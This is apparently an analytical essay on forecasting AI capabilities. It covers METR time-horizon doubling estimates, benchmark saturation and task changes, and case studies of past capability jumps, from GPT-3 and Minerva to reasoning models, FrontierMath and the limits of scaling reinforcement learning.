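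Estimates of the doubling time for recent models varied a lot. Kwa and colleagues estimated 143 days from models released in 2024. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave about 185 days for the same year and about 135 days for 2025 up to August. In January 2026, METR published estimates for its old and new sets of tasks side by side.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
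|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The next table shows the time horizons that the two doubling times from March 2025 implied for later models, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025. METR's estimates for the first three models use the new tasks, and the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

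| Model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours (5.3–66) |

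The seven-month forecast was below the whole interval for each of the last three models. The four-month forecast was also too low each time, but it stayed inside every interval. It was based on only seven models, and Kwa and colleagues had said they had little confidence in it. METR tested all these models on the same tasks, so the four results aren't independent confirmations.

The evidence was less clear in 2025. On its old tasks, METR had measured time horizons of 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 138 minutes for GPT-5, the latter with an interval of 68 to 281 minutes. Extending the seven-month doubling trend gave 95 minutes for GPT-5, and extending the four-month trend gave 143, both within that interval. Greenblatt concluded at the time that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster. METR's new tasks then raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so the seven-month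 trend's failure became visible only five months after GPT-5 came out.

According to Cotra, the long trend in January 2026 implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, the horizon would have reached 12 hours in July 2026 if it doubled every 196 days, in late April if it doubled every 131 days, and in early March if it doubled every 89 days. Opus 4.6 came out in early February, ahead of all three dates. But the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the measurement alone could not rule out that the horizon had stopped growing.

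METR could not settle which of the revised doubling times was right, because its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The fastest trend, which doubles every 89 days, passes 16 hours in mid-April 2026, when the slowest, which doubles every 196 days, is still at about 9 hours. Even then, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 1.8, which is too little to tell them apart because the usual margin of error for one model is larger.

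### Why the measurements get worse

MMLU is saturated. Lee reports that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, and the differences may be noise. A forecaster who extends scores like these will conclude that progress has stopped, even if the models are still improving.

METR's measure fails differently, by becoming imprecise once a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and harder ones that it can't. Without enough of the harder ones, little limits how high the estimate can go. METR's Joel Becker put the estimate for Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours and told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

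Long tasks were already scarce before Opus 4.6. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning tasks, which OpenAI had openly targeted in training its coding models. Gains on such tasks may be real but still exaggerate progress in other areas.

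Longer tasks help but are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would have to find a programmer willing to spend a month on it. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set.

Changing the tasks can change the trend. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This narrowed the margin of error for Opus 4.5, as intended, lowering its upper end from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 also fell, by 35% and 57%, which made later progress look faster. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 147 days on the old tasks and every 116 days on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly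 different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent speedup came from the change in tasks.

Uncertainty in the human times barely affects the doubling time, but it does affect individual horizons. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widened the horizons' intervals by 14%, and that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Even a correct extrapolation of benchmark results can be wrong about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons at 80% reliability with data on models' performance inside AI companies. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

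This comparison adds a source of error, because Naam's benchmark figures are horizons inferred from ECI scores. The choice of human reference group may also explain part of the gap. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers. A model can therefore have a horizon of several hours when measured against contractors' times and less than an hour when measured against maintainers' times. That would make the level of the horizon misleading for staff work, but it would not by itself explain slower growth.

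### How far back to look

Older results improve a forecast while the pace of progress is steady, because they help average out noise, but once the pace changes they bias the forecast towards the old rate.

Ho and colleagues tested their capability scores on a deliberately hard case by extending the trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models and the acceleration that Epoch AI later confirmed on several metrics. The forecast slightly underestimated capability scores over the following year. The trend already included a few months of faster progress, since their best estimate is that progress sped up in April 2024. Extending the slope from before April would have given scores 0.34 units too low after one year and 0.67 after two. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, the forecast time horizon would have been too short by a factor of 3.5 after one year and 12 after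 two.

A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose a new leading model comes out every two months and each measured horizon is typically off by a factor of 1.4, with independent errors. The forecaster fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon and uses its slope to forecast one year ahead, starting from the correct current level. The middle column gives the forecast's 95% margin of error from noise in the slope. The last column shows how much too low the forecast would be on average if the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four exactly a year ago.

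| Results used | Error from noise | Shortfall after a change of pace |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | up to a factor of 2.7 | none |
| Last two years | up to a factor of 1.4 | a factor of 1.6 |
| Last six years | up to a factor of 1.1 | a factor of 2.3 |

Six years of results are clearly best if the pace hasn't changed. If it has, their small margin of error is misleading because it measures only noise. One year of results adapts fully to a new pace but can easily show a change that never happened. Two years do reasonably well in both cases, although the best length depends on how noisy the results are and how recently the pace changed.

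The errors in METR's horizon estimates are correlated across models, which often helps when estimating the trend. An error shared by all the models barely changes the slope, so Kwa and colleagues trust the doubling time more than any single horizon. Saturation weakens this protection, because the newest models' estimates depend on a few long tasks that hardly affect the older models' estimates. Raising the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 8 hours to 20 would shorten the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 115 days to 80. The doubling time since GPT-2, which had a two-second horizon in 2019, would fall only from 184 days to 168.

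The starting date also determines which part of the scale the results cover. A series that starts in early 2024 includes the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian identified, which shortens the measured doubling time. Starting later avoids this but leaves fewer models to work with.

By late 2026, the fast trend of 2024 and 2025 may itself have become out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a roughly twofold acceleration relative to the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the central estimate is right, a forecast based on the earlier period would, after one year, be behind by a year of progress at the earlier pace. Across the interval, the shortfall would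 range from about four months to two years of such progress.

Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster who accepts the new pace has only about a year of results to measure it from.

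## Which past jumps did the inputs signal in advance?

Developers change their data, methods and budgets every year, so once a jump has happened, it is easy to find an input that explains it. Under a stricter test, an input is a signal only if someone used it to make a public forecast before the result appeared. Forecasts kept inside a company don't count, nor do hypotheses that researchers publish together with the experiment that confirms them.

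For each jump, we can ask what had changed in the inputs, who forecast what from that change, what benchmark results implied at the time, and what happened. A forecaster can correctly predict a jump but be wrong about its date, its size or which skill improves.

### GPT-3 and the early scaling arguments

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training.

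Researchers had already spent several years measuring what scale does. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported that error fell as a power of the amount of training data in every domain tested:

error ≈ αm^β

Here m is the number of training examples and β is a negative exponent. If β is −0.1, halving the error takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much data. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) used such curves to estimate what it would take to reach the accuracy that experts wanted in speech recognition, translation, image classification and language modelling. They found that datasets would have to grow 33 to 971 times and models 6.6 to 456 times, and they expected models to reach hundreds of billions of parameters. GPT-3 reached that size eight months later. But they had assumed an older network design for language, and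 they estimated that training to those targets would take decades to centuries on the systems of the day. They were right about the size of future models but gave no reason to expect a model that large in 2020.

The most direct forecast was OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020. The paper showed that loss fell smoothly with model size, data and compute, in some cases over more than six orders of magnitude, and predicted that larger language models would perform better than existing ones. It was public four months before GPT-3, so it counts as an advance signal.

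In 2018, OpenAI took the rapid growth in compute used for the largest training runs as a reason to prepare for rapid gains in capability. Garfinkel replied in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If past results had taken much more compute than people realised, each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought, and spending could not keep growing that fast.

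The compute trend did break. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would have grown about 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, and GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern began in 2020, puts GPT-3 at only twice AlphaGo Zero's compute. Language capability jumped anyway, because developers were now using that much compute to train language models instead of Go programs. A forecaster who extrapolated only from the largest training runs would have overestimated GPT-3's compute but still correctly predicted a jump.

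After looking at the large language models of 2019 and early 2020, Gwern thought that the gains from scale were starting to shrink. GPT-3 showed no such slowdown. Its loss continued along the curve from January, so the forecast from inputs was more accurate here than a judgment based on the latest models.

Neither the loss curve nor the smaller models showed which tasks GPT-3 would be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for a 13-billion-parameter model and 80% for GPT-3. The paper compares the problem to weather forecasting, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day's weather.

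MMLU shows the same pattern. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would give, and the full model scored 43.9%. The test came out after GPT-3, so nobody could have used it to forecast the jump. Even if it had existed earlier, the smaller models' scores would have given no warning.

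*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) argued that the ability to learn from examples in the prompt might grow strongly with scale, and confirmed this with GPT-3. OpenAI's hypothesis fails the test because it appeared in the same paper as the result, and Gwern describes the ability as unpredicted. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss also fails, because the company published it only with the result.

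Public forecasts of later language models' average benchmark scores were fairly accurate. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden fitted S-curves relating loss to benchmark scores for the eight model sizes in the GPT-3 paper, then used the scaling laws to predict the loss of larger models. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM provided a check in April 2022. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* reports that PaLM's average score was almost exactly on the curve. PaLM scored below the curves for question answering and sentence completion, and above the curve for SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Finnveden adds that two years of better algorithms should have put PaLM ahead of the forecast, so scale alone may have improved scores less than expected.

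Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* later measured the size of such errors. Its extrapolations across a tenfold increase in compute missed the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, by about 6 percentage points. For single tasks in BIG-Bench, the typical error was about 18 points.

### Minerva and the MATH benchmark

Scaling arguments failed badly on mathematics. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The best model solved 6.9% of them. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics solved 40% and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist solved 90%.

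Hendrycks and colleagues forecast scores from model size. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%, so each tenfold increase in size added about 1.3 points. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, or about 10^35 parameters. They concluded that the field would need new algorithms. Later that year, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) similarly estimated that a score of 80% on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, would take 10^16 parameters.

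Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, wanted to know what professional forecasters expected. In August 2021 his group opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* describes the first results.

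| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (resistance to misleading images) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH result was far out in the tail of the forecasters' distribution. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, but this doesn't explain the miss. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of what the group expected for 2026. The Hypermind forecasters did expect a large gain, but they put the score above 50% by 2025, three years too late. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was too optimistic.

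The size of the forecasting error depended partly on the question's closing date. Google's Minerva set the record on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The best published score the day before was 6.9%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been almost six points too high.

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) report enough results in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* to show which inputs produced the jump. They trained PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, had it answer each problem 64 times, and counted the most common answer as its response.

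| System | MATH score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier published result (GPT-2) | 6.9% | |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | 0.26 |
| With further training on mathematics | 33.6% | 1.66 |
| With a vote among 64 answers | 50.3% | 0.69 |

PaLM was 360 times as large as the GPT-2 model but scored only two points higher. The extra mathematical text accounted for almost two-thirds of the total gain in log-odds, although Minerva was trained on only 26 billion tokens of mathematical and related text, about 3% of what PaLM was originally trained on. Size still helped among models trained on this text. A version of Minerva with 8 billion parameters scored 25.4% with voting, about half the largest version's score but twice the contest's forecast.

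Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that a larger model would not be enough, but wrong to expect that progress required new algorithms. Their own results included a clue that training data could help, since a small model first trained on mathematical exercises did about as well as a model 130 times larger without that training. In the same paper, models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering. That result was misleading, because Minerva's method depends on written solutions. An experiment on weak models can make a technique appear harmful even when it works well on strong ones.

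More clues appeared after the contest's forecasters had entered their predictions. By the spring of 2022, researchers had raised PaLM's score on GSM8K to 74.4% by having it write out its reasoning and taking a vote among 40 answers. OpenAI's best public model could already solve 19.1% of MATH, but that score became public only when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the model for comparison. Someone could have used written reasoning, voting and mathematical text to forecast MATH scores. No such forecast seems to have appeared before Minerva, so the inputs did not signal this jump, even though most of them were public.

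A base rate for jumps on new benchmarks would have helped forecasters more. One commenter on Steinhardt's results recalled that the best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. If new benchmarks often see jumps that large, forecasters should have given more weight to high scores on MATH, even without knowing what would cause the jump.

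In July 2022, Steinhardt tried forecasting from inputs himself. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* lists possible improvements to Minerva and what each might add:

- a better way to choose among candidate answers, about 8 points and perhaps as many as 25
- more mathematical training, about 5 points
- a better-trained base model, about 4 points
- better step-by-step reasoning, 3 to 5 points

Together they suggested a gain of 21 points, to 71%, by June 2023. Extending the trend at 2.9 points a month gave 85%. Steinhardt expected progress to slow to about 60% of that pace, as it usually does after a first jump on a new benchmark, and this also gave 71%. He then adjusted slightly towards other forecasters' predictions, which made his final median 73%.

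The result was 69.6%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt calls his reasoning good but not great. A better base model (GPT-4) and better step-by-step reasoning both contributed, as he had predicted. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too, and the record-setting system used less specialised mathematical training than Minerva, not more. Researchers also found a better method for choosing among answers, but it didn't count because they had trained it on data the contest's rules excluded.

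Listing inputs predicted the size of the next gain well, one year ahead and with the causes of the last leap already known. It did no better than extrapolating the trend with a sensible discount, which gave the same number. Without the discount, the trend was off by more than 15 points.

### The reasoning models of late 2024

The first reasoning models combined more reinforcement learning with much more inference compute per answer. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. On that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems and o1 about 74%.

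Researchers had known for years that extra inference compute could substitute for training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that 10 times the training compute improved play about as much as 15 times the inference compute. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson surveyed similar trade-offs for Epoch AI in 2023.

Leopold Aschenbrenner turned this into a forecast in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that models could use only a few hundred tokens of reasoning productively, as if they had only a few minutes to work on a problem, and that a little reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and correct their errors over much longer stretches. If the trade-off found in Hex roughly held, 10,000 times the inference compute would help about as much as 1,000 times the training compute, a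 gain similar to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He expected such changes over the next few years but gave no date for this one.

The first reasoning models appeared three months later and worked much as Aschenbrenner had described, though they used only a small part of the increase in inference compute that he had in mind. At Jones's exchange rate, the longer answers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be worth 7 to 13 times the training compute. That is close to Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for reasoning as a whole, but the match is partly luck, because much of that gain seems to have come from the new training.

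This is the best case in the record for input indicators, but Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until a few months earlier, and a forecaster without that background might have been less confident. He said that the essays rested on public information, his own ideas and what people in the field were discussing. The argument from Hex, at least, was available to anyone.

Benchmark trends did not predict the change of pace, and news about inputs could be just as misleading. In November 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off.

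These reports were fairly accurate about pre-training. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it made much less of an impression than GPT-4 had. But the reports were misleading as evidence that AI progress was stalling. Within weeks of them, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which by the company's own test solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored below 2%.

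A forecaster who saw one input slowing could have avoided the mistake by asking whether developers were moving their money to another. The Reuters article was largely about companies turning to inference compute, and OpenAI's o1 announcement had included charts showing accuracy rising steadily with both reinforcement learning and inference compute, with no plateau in either.

The announcement of o3 also shows why dates matter when scoring forecasts. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3 was announced while a survey of forecasts for 2025 was still collecting answers. The respondents expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human performance on RE-Bench within the year. Within months, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the median human expert on five of the tasks. This result supports their forecast, but anyone who answered after 20 December had already seen o3 and cannot have foreseen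 it.

### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

FrontierMath had been public for about six weeks when o3 scored 25% on it. Fields Medalist Terence Tao, who had looked at some of its hardest problems, thought AI would be unable to solve them for several years. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released and got about 10%, so part of the initial jump depended on the model version and the compute used.

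In July 2025, Epoch AI added a harder level, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

A forecaster could have used the ECI trend to predict a very large rise on Tier 4, which would have been easy to miss from the 5% score alone. Suppose that Tier 4 has a slope of 0.2, close to that of ARC-AGI, and that capability grows by 14 ECI points a year. The log-odds of success then rise by 2.8 a year, and a score of 5% in July 2025 becomes about 58% fourteen months later. Reaching 97.6% in that time at the same slope would take a gain of about 28 points a year, twice the general pace. The comparison is rough because the true slope is unknown, 5% of Tier 4 is only two or three problems, and the revision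 may have made a near-perfect score possible.

The inputs gave a good indication that mathematical skill would jump, because developers were expanding reinforcement learning and mathematics has many problems whose answers a computer can check. In March 2025, Erdil used the reasoning models' leap in mathematics as an example of the discontinuities that forecasters should expect in the coming decade. He also criticised an earlier study for treating scientific work as relatively safe from automation. He did not specifically predict a further jump in mathematics or give a date for one, but the field's rapid progress fits his argument.

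Public forecasts of the gain were too low. In an October 2026 review of AI forecasts, Todd reports having predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected. Models reached 94% by September.

No benchmark could have shown a trend towards solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. This is about 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly a century of continuous work by one agent.

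Some forecasters had expected work on this scale. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that by 2027 the leading companies would have enough inference compute to run millions of copies of an AI researcher in parallel. He meant research on AI itself, but the same computers can run agents that do mathematics. The use of 10,000 agents on this problem became public only when the proof did, so no outsider could have based a forecast on it.

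It is also unclear how much of the result the number of agents explains. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started from someone else's idea, a forecaster should credit less of the result to inference compute and more to that idea, which no input indicator measures.

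### Whether, when, how large and in which skill

The table gives a verdict on the best public forecast based on inputs in each case. Navier–Stokes has its own row because the evidence for it differs from the evidence for FrontierMath.

| Jump | That it would come | When | How large | In which skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes for loss, no for single tasks | No |
| Minerva, 2022 | No | No | No, far too low | No |
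| Reasoning models, 2024 | Yes | No date given | Roughly, in units of training compute | Partly |
| FrontierMath, 2025–26 | Yes | No | No, too low | Yes, broadly |
| Navier–Stokes, 2026 | Only that large-scale agent work would be possible | No | No | No |

The first column looks better than it should because every row is a jump, so someone who predicted a jump every year would score perfectly. There were also many forecasts to choose from, and people remember the ones that came true. The column shows that the information existed and that at least one person had read it correctly, but not how often similar information led to nothing.

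The forecasts consistently got the timing wrong. In each case the last step was a decision inside a company, such as paying for a model 117 times as large or assigning thousands of agents to one problem. Outsiders could learn from compute trends and published methods what a developer could do, but not when one would do it or announce it. The forecasts more often predicted a jump too late than too early, so a forecaster who sees that everything needed for a jump is public should allow for it happening within months.

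Forecasts of a jump's size were most accurate in units close to the inputs. OpenAI's scaling laws predicted loss, and the exchange rate from Hex predicted savings in training compute. Hendrycks and colleagues were off by more than twenty orders of magnitude when they converted inputs to benchmark scores, because they drew a straight line through scores near the bottom of an S-curve and held the training data fixed.

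Forecasts of which skills would improve got better over time. In 2020 nobody could predict which abilities a larger model would gain, and forecasters still can't infer that from scale. Reinforcement learning is more informative because developers have to choose which tasks to train on and need a way to check the answers. By 2025 this made mathematics and programming the obvious candidates for rapid gains, since companies had explicitly targeted both, according to Epoch AI.

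## When have forecasts from inputs been wrong?

Arguments from inputs helped some people foresee the reasoning models of late 2024. Similar arguments have also led forecasters to expect jumps that turned out to be late or small, and slowdowns that had not appeared by late 2026.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had early access, said it used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. He found everything a little better, in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI's launch announcement compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model released a month earlier.

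| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

Whether these gains are disappointing depends on what one expected from ten times the compute. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), notes that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. GPT-4.5's tenfold increase was therefore half a step on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was expecting as much improvement from a tenfold increase as from a hundredfold one.

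An ordinary scaling curve would have predicted GPT-4.5's gains better. Ho and colleagues measured a slope in Llama models that implies a gain of about 10 ECI points from ten times the compute. That would add 0.8 to the log-odds of success on a benchmark where success rises slowly with ECI, such as WeirdML, and 2.1 on one where it rises quickly, such as ARC-AGI. GPT-4.5's log-odds gains over GPT-4o were 0.8 in science, 1.7 in mathematics and 0.3 in software. Only the software gain is clearly below this range, although GPT-4o is an imperfect baseline because OpenAI never disclosed its training compute.

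The o3-mini model was the bigger problem for a forecaster who watched only pre-training, because it beat GPT-4.5 on all three tests at a small fraction of the price. OpenAI charged developers $150 per million tokens of GPT-4.5's output, 15 times the price for GPT-4o, and announced in April that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service.

GPT-4.5 was weak evidence that pre-training had stopped working. In August 2025, Greenblatt thought pre-training was yielding less than it used to, and that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pre-trained model. By the following spring, he expected training compute to increase substantially that year, probably mostly for pre-training, and to bring large returns (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026).

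### Eight-hour horizons by August 2025

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought very fast progress was quite plausible because developers were about to expand reinforcement learning greatly, programming tasks suited it, and larger training runs might start to work well. He thought METR's 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August, and that models might also nearly saturate SWE-bench Verified and solve 75% to 80% of Cybench.

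To reach the forecast level from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February, the horizon would have had to double every 53 days. GPT-5's horizon in August was 138 minutes, a doubling every 126 days. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days, and thought the data also fitted a one-time bump from o3 followed by roughly the historical pace. The inputs had grown much as he expected, with large increases in reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but he had overestimated how quickly they would raise the horizon.

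The forecast looks less wrong in hindsight. On METR's newer tasks, the upper end of GPT-5's 95% interval was exactly eight hours. The first model with a central estimate above eight hours was Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, so by this measure the jump came six months later than forecast.

Soon after GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt revised his forecast to have the horizon double about every 170 days for two years, and he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. The new forecast was soon too low. Starting from GPT-5's 138 minutes, it implied 3.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and METR measured 4.8 hours on the same set of tasks. That gap is well within the margin of error, but Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations again. By spring he had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to a little under 30%.

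He had also misjudged where reinforcement learning would help most. He had expected horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. In the spring of 2026 he estimated that they were about 20 times as long, and he thought well over 100 times was plausible. On the easy-to-check tasks, a model can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them, so an occasional bad decision does little harm.

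In Greenblatt's own trials, reported by Redwood Research, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects after he had spent an hour or two writing instructions. On a hard AI research task, where progress depended on choosing good ideas, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. So the forecast that reinforcement learning would produce a leap was more accurate for one kind of programming than METR's average suggests.

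### The case for a slowdown

Greenblatt's early forecast assumed that developers could still expand reinforcement learning a lot. Other forecasters asked what would happen when developers could not expand it any further.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, begins with how little compute developers had used to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. OpenAI had used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained R1, a model about as good as o1, with roughly 6 × 10^23 operations of reinforcement learning, a fifth of what it used for pre-training. The largest training runs used over 10^26 operations, about 170 times as much as R1's reinforcement learning. A developer who scales up tenfold every three to five months would close that gap in 7 to 11 months. After that, compute for reinforcement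 learning could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

OpenAI's charts suggested that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about the same amount to a model's score. If so, slowing from tenfold growth every four months to fourfold growth a year would cut the yearly gain from scaling up reinforcement learning by 80%, because there would be only 0.6 tenfold steps a year instead of three. Epoch AI said only that progress might slow. It could slow even sooner if developers run short of suitable problems, or stay fast if better data and algorithms turn out to have caused most of the gains.

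In October 2025, Ord made a more pessimistic argument by comparing two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. In log-odds, the gains are 2.8 and 1.4, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same improvement, or 10,000 times the compute to match a hundredfold increase in inference. A later chart for o3, in which the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, fitted this estimate.

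Ord then used the exchange rate from board games and similar work by Epoch AI, where 100 times the training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times the inference compute. At that rate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He estimated that developers had already increased it by about that much while at most doubling their total training cost, because they had started with almost none. The table shows why they could not repeat this.

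| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pre-training | Effect of another tenfold increase on total training cost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He thought another tenfold increase might produce one more jump, but expected cheap scaling to end after that. He also believed that pre-training had stalled, so in his view only inference compute was left, and a company has to pay for that each time someone uses the model. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord also warned that the cost per use would have to grow exponentially for progress to stay on trend.

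In February 2026, one forecaster used this reasoning to predict when progress would slow. If the expansion of reinforcement learning had caused the faster doublings since 2024, the extra speed should fade once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The forecaster's best guess was that progress would begin to slow in 2026 and that horizons would again double every seven months in 2027. The forecaster made an exception for the possibility that AI would become useful enough to speed up research inside the companies.

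Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), published the same month, disputes two of Ord's premises. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. This reduces the burden on users, but it doesn't show that the frontier will keep advancing, because inference for the newest capability is still the most expensive.

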